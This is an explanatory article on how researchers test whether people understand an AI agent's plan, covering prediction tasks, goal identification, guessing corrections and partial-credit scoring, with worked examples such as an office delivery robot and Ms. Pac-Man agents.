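# Measuring whether people understand an AI agent's plan: prediction tests, error-finding tasks and self-report

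## What does it mean to understand an agent's plan, and how can a study tell?

Explainable planning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to build agents that can explain what they are going to do and why. These agents include planners, which search for a course of action before they act, reinforcement-learning agents, which learn how to act from rewards, and assistants that run on language models. An explanation is meant to help people understand the agent better, and researchers check whether it does in several ways. They ask people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, judge whether a plan is sound, or find a mistake that the researchers planted. They also ask people how well they understood the agent and how much they trust it. Much of the vocabulary comes from the wider field of explainable AI (XAI), which also covers systems that make single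 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

### A robot takes the long corridor

Suppose a robot in an office building has to carry a parcel from the mail room to a desk at the far end of the floor. The short corridor takes 60 seconds and passes three private offices. The long corridor takes 90 seconds and passes none. The robot's designers have set it to count every second as one unit of cost and every private office it passes as 15 units. The short corridor therefore costs 60 + 3 × 15 = 105, the long one costs 90, and the robot takes the long one. The person waiting at the desk sees it set off in what looks like the wrong direction. (This is a simplified version of a case that Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, put to people in an experiment.)

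A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take to reach a goal. For example, a robot might plan to leave the mail room, turn left, follow the long corridor and stop at the desk. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a planning problem by the facts that can be true or false of the world, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A plan is valid if carrying it out from the starting state achieves the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less. The robot's plan is optimal at a cost of 15 per office, but anyone who sets that cost below 10 should prefer the short corridor.

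A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it may encounter. The robot's policy covers what it does when a crate blocks the long corridor, or when it starts from the kitchen instead of the mail room. Someone can memorize the robot's plan for today without knowing its policy.

What a person believes about how the agent works and what it will do is the person's mental model of it. Suppose the person at the desk believes that the robot simply minimises travel time. In that mental model the offices cost nothing, the short corridor costs 60 and the long one 90, and the plan looks like a blunder. Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation as a way of correcting the mental model until the plan makes sense in it. Here a single correction is enough: passing a private office costs 15. A vaguer message, that the robot prefers to avoid private offices, would also remove the surprise,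 but the person still could not work out what the robot would do if the short corridor passed only one office. (It would take the short corridor, at a cost of 75.)

### What each measure asks

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. A study can record only what people do and say, so every study uses some proxy for understanding. Studies using the main proxies ask participants quite different questions.

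| Kind of measure | Question about the robot | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | Which way will it turn next? | What the robot does |
| Goal prediction | What is it trying to do: arrive as fast as possible, avoid private offices at any cost, or balance the two? | The goal its designers gave it |
| Counterfactual prediction | What would have to change for it to take the short corridor? | What the robot does after the change |
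| Judging the plan | Is this plan the best one for you? | The person's own priorities |
| Self-report | How well do you feel you understand the robot? | Nothing outside the person's opinion |

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the prediction questions more precisely. For forward prediction, the person sees a state *s* and an explanation of the policy π, then picks the agent's action π(*s*) from a list. Their example is a soldier in a small grid world who protects a villager from skeletons. The options for the next-action question include north, south and attack. Those for the goal question include "protect the villager" and odder goals such as dying as soon as possible. Those for the counterfactual question are changes to the world, such as moving the villager or removing a skeleton. They also note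 that each test restricts what the explanation may contain. An explanation that the robot is balancing speed against privacy would reveal the answer to the goal question, but the person would still have to work out the robot's next turn.

Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants whether a robot's plan was the best one available. They gave each participant priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, and then showed maps on which the robot proposed a delivery route. Half the routes were optimal for the participant's priorities, and the researchers had computed the rest from different priorities. All 99 participants saw the proposed route's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw up to three alternative routes, with what the robot would gain and lose by taking each.

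These explanations multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.8. Based on the study's regression estimates, a typical participant's chance of answering correctly rose from roughly 68% to 89% when the route suited the priorities, and from roughly 44% to 75% when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. Participants' confidence ratings hardly differed between suitable and unsuitable routes, even though their accuracy did.

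Sukkerd and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is a proxy for understanding the robot's reasoning. It is a good proxy in that people who use such a robot need to make this judgement. However, someone who sees an alternative with a lower total next to the proposed route can answer "no" by comparing the two totals, without learning how the robot weighs time against privacy. That person might do badly at predicting the robot's route through another building.

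Some studies use several proxies for understanding at once. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), the researchers analysed how deeply participants could explain aloud what a spreadsheet agent had done and why, gave them a questionnaire, and logged what they clicked and which problems they found.

### Tested understanding, perceived understanding, satisfaction and trust

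Tested understanding is what a person shows on a task with a known right answer. Perceived understanding is how well the person says they understand. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) uses a typical question to measure perceived understanding, "How well do you understand the steps the AI agent took", answered on a seven-point scale. The person at the desk might choose the top of such a scale while wrongly believing that the robot took the long way because somebody was mopping the short corridor.

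Satisfaction is harder to separate from perceived understanding, because an influential definition combines the two. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Its questionnaire also covers other things, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and is useful to the person's goals. A person can be satisfied and still be wrong about the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that misleading explanations may satisfy users when they match what the users want to hear. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020) reports that personalised explanations of a robot's route improved user satisfaction. That is evidence that people liked the explanations, but not that they could have said where the robot would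 go next.

Trust is also different from understanding. Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and they note that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust. The person at the desk might hand the robot a confidential file every morning without learning why it takes the long corridor. People can also doubt an agent they say they understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners who use AI agents, in which 73.0% said they fully understood how their assistants behave and 62.6% expressed doubt about actions the agents claimed to be taking, so some must have said both.

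The choice of measure matters because the same explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on another. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), many participants who received partly incorrect explanations still said they understood how the AI worked, but they predicted its decisions much less accurately, so ratings alone would have overstated the quality of those explanations.

### Comprehension, enabledness and six abilities

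Understanding may be several things, though so far the word has stood for one thing that different studies measure in different ways. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides it into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". Comprehension is knowledge that a person can put into words, including how a thing works. Enabledness is being able to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep.

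Their main example is a short computer program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and repeats certain lines. A person with deep comprehension also sees how the counter ends the repetition, and perhaps notices that the program will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness lets a person make the song start at 77, and deep enabledness lets them rearrange the code to correct the grammar.

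For the robot, shallow comprehension would be knowing that it took the long route to avoid the offices. Deep comprehension would include knowing how much longer it will travel for a given gain in privacy. A person who can send the robot to a different desk has shallow enabledness. A person who can adjust its costs so that it takes the short corridor at night, when the offices are empty, has much deeper enabledness.

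A person can have enabledness without comprehension, or the reverse, for a while, although Buschmeier and colleagues argue that the two don't develop independently and that the deepest enabledness requires some comprehension. Native English speakers use "I am walking" and "I walk" correctly without being able to say what governs the choice. Similarly, a receptionist who has watched a robot for months may predict every turn but be unable to explain why it makes them. A study that measured only whether people can give reasons would miss the receptionist's ability to predict the robot's turns.

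Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, make abilities the whole basis of their account. They propose six clusters:

- Recognizing: knowing what a piece of information stands for, such as that a line on the map is the robot's route.
- Assessing: judging accurately when something about the system is inadequate, such as a slow route for an urgent parcel.
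- Predicting: anticipating what the system will do.
- Intervening: acting on the system to get a chosen result. This requires reasoning backwards, from the robot in the short corridor to the change that would put it there.
- Explaining: giving the causes of what happened, or describing how the parts work together.
- Designing: specifying the parts and their organisation so that the whole system meets its requirements.

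Speith and colleagues arrange these abilities as a pyramid, from recognizing at the bottom to designing at the top, with intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is only a tendency, since a person can see that a route is bad even if they could not have predicted it, and can explain a route without knowing enough about the building to say whether it was appropriate. Not every explanation should aim for the top. The person at the desk probably needs to assess and predict, while the technician who maintains the robot needs to intervene.

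One objection to equating understanding with abilities is that abilities only result from understanding. A person may understand a robot but lack the words to explain it. Another may repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess the robot's next turn correctly because there are only two corridors. Speith and colleagues reply that repeating an explanation is not really explaining and a lucky guess is not really predicting. They say a careful study can detect both by having people rephrase the explanation or make predictions across a range of changed situations. They also hold that self-reports are inadequate because they cannot separate a sense of understanding from the abilities that should go with it. They concede that any such test remains a fallible proxy on a more demanding philosophical view, but they aim to give researchers a usable concept rather than define what understanding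 ultimately is.

That position seems reasonable, but it is easy to overstate. Speith and colleagues write only that someone who understands something typically has the relevant abilities, and that having them to a higher degree means understanding more. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns this into a strict condition, under which a person understands something if and only if they have one or several of those abilities. Read literally, this would mean that the person at the desk understands the robot's plan just because they can recognize the line on the map. For a study, it is therefore more useful to ask which ability the person needs and how much of it.

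### Real tasks, simplified tasks and evaluation without people

Researchers must also decide how closely their test should resemble real use. They usually describe this with terms from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three kinds of evaluation.

In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, or part of it, in the real setting. For instance, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and researchers test whether the explanations improve the diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, which lets researchers recruit lay people and spend less. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers use no human participants and score the explanation or the system on a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. Ideally, earlier experiments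 have already shown that the property helps people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give forward and counterfactual prediction as examples of human-grounded evaluation, calling them "forward simulation" and "counterfactual simulation". They specify that in forward simulation the right answer is the system's own output, whether or not that output is correct. If a fault sends the robot into a broom cupboard, a person who predicted this is right. If people were judging whether the plan is sound, the right answer would be that going into the cupboard is a mistake, which is one reason to keep the two tasks separate.

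The term "proxy task" can be confusing because Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluation without people, whereas other researchers, including Sukkerd and colleagues, apply "proxy" to tests that people take. In this wider sense, a proxy task is any simplified test that stands in for the real use of an explanation. The delivery-robot experiment is an example, because its participants were online workers who applied priorities the researchers had given them and were not waiting for deliveries from the robot. An application-grounded version would follow people who work in the building and have to decide whether to accept the robot's route based on their own priorities, with their own deliveries at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which features of a real task a simplified one must keep.

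## How is a prediction test built and scored?

A prediction test takes much the same form whether the agent is a delivery robot or a program that plays board games. For the office robot, researchers could build one like this:

1. Choose the states to ask about, such as ten floor maps with the robot waiting at the mail room door.
2. Show participants the maps along with an explanation of how the robot chooses its route. A control group sees the maps alone.
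3. Hide the route that the robot takes.
4. Ask which corridor the robot will take, and record the answer.
5. Run the robot's policy on the same map, and count the answer as right if the two match.

The score is usually the share of right answers. A score of 80% can mean different things depending on which maps the researchers chose, what participants learned before the test, and whether the explanation contained the answer.

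*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a fairly well-controlled version of the test that used a simulated classifier instead of an agent. The researchers generated wandering curves and added a bump to each one at a random place, upwards for class A and downwards for class B. The wandering was about as large as the bumps, which made the bumps hard to spot by eye. A heatmap laid over each curve marked, more or less accurately, the part that decided the class. In 20 practice trials, participants predicted the class and then saw the AI's answer. In 20 test trials, they predicted the class from the curve and heatmap but never saw the AI's answer. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50% on average.

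### Which states to ask about

Suppose the fastest route is also the one the robot takes on eight of the ten office maps. A person who wrongly believes that the robot minimises travel time will predict those eight routes correctly and score 80%. Only the person's answers on the other two maps can reveal the mistaken belief.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of states matters. They used demonstrations to teach people how simulated agents behave. One agent was a delivery robot whose penalty for crossing mud is three times its penalty for taking a step, so it makes a two-step detour around mud but goes straight through if the detour takes four. Participants knew that mud and steps mattered but had to work out how much. They then predicted the robot's whole route in environments they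 had not seen.

The researchers estimated beforehand how hard each environment would be. They considered the beliefs about the robot's costs that a participant might plausibly hold after the demonstrations, and calculated what share of them would lead to the correct route. If most of them would, the environment is easy, because even a participant with a vague or partly wrong idea of the robot can get it right. The same participants got 86% of the easy environments right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

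The choice of states changed which teaching method looked better when Lee and colleagues compared two ways of selecting demonstrations. On easy environments, participants scored 90% with the older method and 83% with the new one, but on hard environments they scored 37% with the older method and 44% with the new one.

Participants can also score well by working out the sensible answer and assuming that the system agrees. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict whether a model would classify a movie review as positive or negative, and whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. They balanced the test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so that participants gained nothing by judging the review themselves. Competent planners and game-playing agents create the same problem because they mostly do what a sensible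 person would do, so a test of them needs some states in which they do something else.

### What participants see before they answer

An explanation can reveal the answer to a prediction test. LIME, one of the methods Hase and Bansal tested, lists the features that pushed a model towards its decision and gives a predicted probability for each class, so anyone who sees its output for a test item can read off the model's likely decision. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of items and tested them on another. They point out that three earlier studies had used the same items for both.

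Their forward prediction test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's decisions but no explanations, and then predicted its decisions on 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new items again. The change between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations. Participants had to answer every question, because if they could skip some, an explanation that applied to very few cases would look better than it was.

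Studies of agents test people on different cases from the ones explained by moving the agent or changing the map. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people watched an agent that started in the top-left room of a small grid world, then predicted what it would do from the top-right room. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people read why a team of agents had failed at a task on one map, then made predictions about a second map.

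Showing the explanation with the test item is sometimes acceptable. In the study with the curves, the heatmap marked where the bump was but not which way it pointed, so participants still had to look at the curve and apply the rule. But showing the explanation tests whether people can use it to work out a decision, while removing it tests whether they have learned something about the policy that they can apply to new cases.

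Feedback also teaches people about the agent. In an experiment with a game called Four Towers, participants saw the agent's real choice and the explanation after each of 14 predictions. They could get better at predicting just by watching the agent, so an average over all 14 predictions mixes early guesses with later, better-informed ones. Separate practice trials avoid this. In the curve study, the group with fully accurate heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial, well before the part of the study that counted.

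A study needs participants who see everything except the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study, partly to reveal whether people are guessing at random or favouring certain answers. Comparing results only with random guessing would be misleading. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants predicted 63% of the model's decisions on reviews and 71% on incomes before they saw any explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. However, every participant then went through the 16 examples a second time with explanations, and no group went through them twice without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from studying the examples again.

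### Next action, goal, sub-goal or counterfactual

Gyevnar and Towers add a question about sub-goals to the next-action, goal and counterfactual questions, and they list strengths and weaknesses for all four. Sub-goals are the smaller aims that an agent pursues on the way to its overall goal.

| Task | What the person predicts | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | The agent's next action, or its next few | Easy to check; works in any environment | Hard to set up when there are very many actions; can be easy to guess; explains little about long tasks |
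| Goal | The agent's overall goal, from a list | Still works when the environment varies; easy to measure | Needs several reward functions, with a description and a trained agent for each |
| Sub-goal | What the agent will try to achieve next | Explains a lot about long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What change to the state would make the agent act differently | Easy to check; works in any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

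Next-action prediction is the easiest of these to set up, because the researchers only have to run the policy on a set of states. It works less well for agents that take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. If the researchers asked for the office robot's next movement at every second of its 90-second trip, the answer would be "straight on" nearly every time, except at the junction outside the mail room, where the robot makes the interesting decision. A person who always answered "straight on" would score close to 100% without knowing anything about private offices. The researchers could ask only about junctions, but they would then be choosing which of the robot's actions matter, which is part of what an explanation should tell people.

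Gyevnar and Towers argue that a developer looking for faults would have to go through hundreds of explanations of single actions, and might still not see what the agent was doing overall. Asking participants to predict several actions at once helps, and Lee and colleagues went furthest by asking for the whole route. They marked any optimal route as correct and any other answer as wrong, so a participant who misjudged a single detour got no credit for the question.

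Goal prediction takes more preparation. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward function. The first agent earned a point for every dot it ate. The second earned points for eating energy pills and ghosts. The third gained half a point for every time step it stayed alive, and the fourth lost half a point for every time step, so it learned to die quickly. They then took 20 moments of play and explained what each agent would do at each one. This gave 80 questions for each type of explanation, all with the same four goals as options.

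Every moment of play appears with all four agents, so the picture of the game contains no clue to the answer, and a person who ignores the explanation can expect to be right 25% of the time. The explanation can still make one option too easy. One type of explanation listed the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 time steps, and only the agent whose goal was to die had negative ones. Participants identified that goal 50.5% of the time, probably by noticing the minus signs, but stayed close to chance on the other three.

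Sub-goals fall between these extremes. For the soldier in Gyevnar and Towers's grid world, a sub-goal might be to cross the nearest bridge. Questions about sub-goals suit long tasks, and the explanation can mention the next action or the final goal without giving away the answer. But a trained agent need not contain anything that corresponds to a sub-goal. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish the true one, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. Participants are then partly predicting the researchers' judgments.

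Counterfactual prediction has two forms. In Gyevnar and Towers's, the person looks for a change that would alter the agent's action. In the other, the researchers make the change and the person predicts the result. Hase and Bansal used the second because it is easier to run on a large scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to test explanations of language models' answers.

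The first form is harder to mark because a question can have several right answers. The office robot would take the short corridor if the long one were blocked, or if two of the three private offices became storerooms, which would lower the short corridor's cost from 105 to 75. Turning only one office into a storeroom would lower it to 90, which is a tie. The researchers can check any single proposal by running the policy, but they have to search for the smallest change that works.

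### Correcting for guessing

Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable. The usual correction is

corrected score = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the share of right answers and *c* is the chance level. A score of 0 means that people did no better than guessing, 1 means they got everything right, and a negative score means they did worse than guessing.

With the best explanation that Towers and colleagues tested, a video of the agent in a similar situation, participants identified the right goal out of four 53% of the time. In the curve study, participants with fully accurate heatmaps predicted the right class out of two 69% of the time. The second figure looks much better, but the corrected scores are nearly the same:

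- Four options: (0.53 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.37
- Two options: (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38

The formula assumes that a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected share of right answers is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. School examiners have long used an equivalent rule. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as the number of right answers minus *W*/(*C* − 1), where *W* is the number of wrong answers and *C* the number of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of AI models' understanding of art, applies the correction question by question because its questions have different numbers of options.

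Real test-takers may have partial knowledge or be misled, rather than simply knowing the answer or guessing. Someone who can rule out one of four goals and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.11, even though they may not know any answer for certain. Someone who has been misled can score below zero. Frary therefore warns against reading corrected scores as what people would have got if guessing were impossible. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of vision, uses the same correction but notes that its usual justification makes sense for yes/no questions and not for tasks where people identify one item out of several, as they do in most prediction tests.

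People also favour some options over others, which distorts comparisons between goals. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants whose explanation simply described the agent's next action were right on 46.5% of the questions about the agent that tried to survive. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so a person who picked it that often at random would be right on 36% of those questions, rather than the 25% expected from picking each option equally often. The overall average isn't affected, because each goal was the right answer equally often.

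When each person answers only a few questions, some will do well by luck. Participants in this study answered four goal questions for each type of explanation. If all 100 had guessed, about five would have got three or more right. With the video explanation, 44 people did, compared with nine, eight and five for the other three explanations.

Although 0.37 and 0.38 are nearly equal, they don't show that the video and the heatmap are equally good explanations, because picking a goal and predicting a class are different tasks. Some curves were also so ambiguous that even a person who applied the rule perfectly might have got them wrong. The averages also hide the spread of scores. In the curve study, some people given accurate heatmaps predicted nearly everything correctly, while others stayed close to chance.

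### When there are many possible actions

A person who half understands the agent will sometimes pick the right option out of four, but rarely out of dozens. Right-or-wrong scoring then gives no more credit for picking the agent's second choice than for picking its worst.

A prediction test can hardly show a difference between groups when almost everyone gets a question right or almost everyone gets it wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They used an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, in which a player needed four in a row to win. They divided 86 people into eight groups, which saw different combinations of three explanatory charts or no chart. Participants watched the agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another. Ten people got the first move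 right, three got the second and three got the third. About nine in ten got the fourth, which was a winning move. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

Their solution is to give partial credit based on the agent's own preferences. This agent gave every square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. From these values Koujalgi and colleagues derive four measures:

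- Loss in value: the value of the agent's move minus the value of the move that the person predicted.
- Loss in rank: how many places the predicted move comes below the agent's move when all moves are ordered by value.
- Discretized loss in rank: the same thing turned into school grades. Apart from the exact answer, the agent's top four squares earn an A, the next four a B, the next four a C, the next four a D, and all the others an F.
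- Modified rank-biased overlap: a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a group's most popular predictions match the agent's order of preference, with more weight on the top of the list.

Two mistakes with the same loss in rank can have quite different losses in value. At the first prediction, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009. At the second prediction, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Picking the second-best square meant a loss in rank of 1 both times, but the loss in value was 0.0109 the first time and 0.0427 the second, about four times as much. Loss in value therefore shows that the first decision was close. Loss in rank is more useful when the agent's values have no clear meaning.

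The last measure needed a modified formula because the standard one could score a less accurate group higher. The standard formula gave 0.57 to a group in which everyone predicted the fourth move correctly, and 0.65 to a group in which some people were wrong. The modified formula gives the first group 1.000 and the second 0.955.

In this experiment, partial credit showed only one significant difference. On the first prediction, people who saw one pair of charts picked worse squares than the other groups. Their average loss in rank was 15.4, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no chart. The *p*-value was .042, which is weak evidence given that there were four predictions to compare. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed the Four Towers experiment, in which 124 people predicted which of four areas a tank would attack. Neither right-or-wrong scoring nor partial credit showed any difference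 between the explanations.

Partial credit can also turn a question that was too hard into one that is too easy. On the second move, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, which was one of the agent's highest-ranked squares, so partial credit raised all of their grades from "wrong" to an A. Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish this natural clustering of scores, which no scoring method can or should remove, from the artificial clustering caused by giving no credit for near misses. They say it is still unclear whether their measures are good enough.

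This scoring method has two further limits. It requires values for the actions the agent rejected, so it can't be used with an agent that outputs only its chosen action. A small loss also doesn't mean that the person was nearly right about the agent. If the short corridor in the office passed two private offices, both routes would cost the robot 90, and a person who predicted either one would have a loss of zero. That is a fair score for the prediction, since the routes are equally good by the robot's measure, but someone who thinks the robot considers only speed gets the same score as someone who worked out the costs.

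Partial credit was more informative than right-or-wrong scoring when researchers looked at predictions one at a time. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the explanations for a similar board-game agent. Thirty-four people used the original version and 35 used a revised one, each making 17 predictions over three games. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the versions on only one prediction, while loss in value, the partial-credit score, showed a visible difference on six.

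The participants' comments pointed to a display, included only in the revised version, of the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. On three of the six predictions, the game was still heading the same way, and picking a move from the old list usually worked. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date, but people who had seen it chose from it significantly more often than people who had not. In an average over all 17 predictions, the help and the harm would have partly canceled out. Hamid and colleagues identified the six predictions by looking at the graphs rather than by a statistical test, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, the outdated list is a plausible explanation for the pattern, which a new experiment could test.

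## What have prediction tests found about explanations of agents?

Early prediction tests often used real-time strategy games. For instance, Madumal and colleagues (2020) had people predict what a reinforcement-learning agent would do in such a game. Researchers have since used the method with agents in simple grid worlds, robots that describe their own plans, and language models. Explanations raised scores a lot in some of these studies and hardly at all in others.

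### Which way will the agent go?

A reinforcement-learning agent typically reduces what it has learned about an action to one number, the total future reward it expects. A robot that has learned to avoid stairs keeps only a lower number for the route past them, which doesn't show why that route is worse. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover the reason by training extra models alongside the agent. Each extra model learns about one source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, and estimates how strongly that source affects each state. When a person asks why the agent did not go another way, the system simulates both routes, compares the average influence of each source along them, and fills in a template with the result. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent through regions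 influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer".

Researchers tested explanations of an agent's behaviour on 81 people in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but participants did not know which. In each of three episodes they predicted whether the agent would go up or down, and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: an experiential explanation, a heatmap of the reward the agent expected from each square, or two numbers giving the average expected reward along each route.

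The researchers rigged the first episode so that every participant began with a wrong guess to correct. Whichever way a participant guessed, the researchers made the shape on that side the dangerous one. They kept the same shape dangerous for the rest of the test and counted only the second and third predictions.

| What participants saw after each prediction | People | Both predictions right | Average rating for understandability (out of 5) | Called the explanation useful |
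|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 21 | 86% | 4.38 | 81% |
| Two average rewards | 21 | 67% | 3.28 | 48% |
| Heatmap | 19 | 63% | 3.00 | 32% |
| The right answer only | 20 | 55% | – | – |

Guessing would get both predictions right 25% of the time, so people learned quite a lot just from seeing the right answers. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report a significant advantage for experiential explanations over the right answer alone, but not over the other two explanations. Even the significant result is doubtful, because the test statistic they give (χ² = 4.404) is significant with one degree of freedom, as in a comparison of two groups, but not with the three they list. The two best groups differ by four people, 18 out of 21 against 14 out of 21.

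The three explanations ranked in the same order by rating as by prediction score. Experiential explanations also had the highest average for satisfaction, completeness and every other quality that participants rated except trust. This is only weak evidence that ratings can show which explanation is more useful, because three explanations have just six possible orders, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

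Participants also wrote why they made each prediction. Of those who saw experiential explanations, 71% mentioned the kinds of information the explanations contained, such as objects and how safe or rewarding they were. The figures were 28% among people shown the two average rewards and 21% among those shown the heatmap, and both groups relied more on what the agent had done before. However, people who used the experiential explanations in their reasoning got both predictions right about 85% of the time, no better than their group as a whole.

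The MiniGrid test suited this kind of explanation because participants lacked one fact, which shape was dangerous, and the explanation supplied it. The extra models also only approximate the agent. Actions chosen from them alone matched the agent's 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in states where the influences were strongest.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also adapted the method to Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which the agent has to gather materials, make tools and finally dig up a diamond. Many sources of reward affect each choice, so the explanations for Crafter cover only an action and the few steps after it. The researchers also made a version with different pictures, in which a tree looks like a rock and the diamond looks like an electric torch. This makes it harder for people to rely on what they know about Minecraft. The prediction scores in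 the table all come from MiniGrid, so they don't show whether short templates still help when an agent has to do a dozen things in order.

Later work has described a situation in which the agent would have done what the user expected, instead of describing the route it rejected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* presents a model that works backwards from the expected action to such a situation. For the office robot, this might be a short corridor with only one private office. The researchers report that these explanations significantly increased users' understanding.

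### Guessing the goal from part of a plan

Robots usually describe their plans in order, starting with the first action. Persiani and Hellström (2025) argue in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* that this is inefficient, because the opening actions are often the same whatever the robot is trying to do. Their robot first mentions the actions that would most reduce the listener's uncertainty.

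Suppose that a listener considers three plans equally likely, all of the same length. The listener's uncertainty about the true plan is −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability they give it. At the start this is −log₂(1/3), or about 1.58 bits. What happens next depends on the action that the robot mentions:

- An action that belongs to all three plans leaves *P* at 1/3, so the listener learns nothing.
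- An action that belongs to two of them raises *P* to 1/2. One bit of uncertainty remains, and the listener has gained 0.58 bits.
- An action that belongs only to the true plan raises *P* to 1 and removes all the uncertainty.

The algorithm scores every combination of a given number of actions in this way and picks the best. Persiani and Hellström assume that the listener already knows how the robot plans and is unsure only about the robot's goal and some facts about its surroundings.

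They tested the method on ten people with 12 scenarios in a simulated warehouse. In each scenario, the robot had to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of them it also needed to recharge. Participants saw a map and one sentence of the plan, then two sentences, then three, and so on. At every step they chose among three candidate goals or answered that they didn't know. The sentences came in plan order, reverse order or the informative order, and the order varied at random between scenarios.

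Participants in the informative condition picked the right goal 85% of the time after hearing 20% of the plan, or about two actions. Participants needed to hear about half the plan to do as well when the actions were given in reverse order, and almost all of it when they were given in plan order.

Ten people are enough to support the conclusion that plan order is slow in this warehouse, because the difference was large (*p* = .0014). The advantage over reverse order is much less certain, since its *p*-value of .04 would not be significant after a standard correction for making two comparisons. The 85% figure is also rough. The 120 scenarios were split three ways, so it is based on about 40 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, but each person contributed several runs, so the true margin is probably wider.

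The main limitation is that the informative order nearly gives away the answer, which a larger sample would not fix. In one example, the robot's first three sentences state its goal, which is to grab a red circle, grab a blue cube and leave by the bottom door. In plan order, the same description begins with the central corridor and the warehouse doors. Persiani and Hellström recognise that their method tends to communicate the goal first, and this may be what a worker who meets a robot in a corridor wants. But a high score then shows that people can match a stated goal to a list, and is little evidence of whether they could predict the robot's route. A useful comparison group would have been given the goal in a single sentence. The study's outlook is also older than its date suggests, since it cites nothing published after 2021.

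### How well do people predict from watching alone?

Any explanation has to improve on what people can work out for themselves. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this baseline while testing ROTE, a program that predicts an agent's behaviour. ROTE writes many short programs that might produce the behaviour and gives more weight to those that fit what the agent has done.

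The agents moved around a grid of walls and coloured blocks, following one of ten scripts that the researchers had written. Some scripts were routines, such as moving left until hitting a wall and then right until hitting another. Others had a purpose, such as carrying a green block to a corner. Participants received no explanations. They watched three earlier runs by the same agent and the first 20 moves of a new run, then predicted the next five moves.

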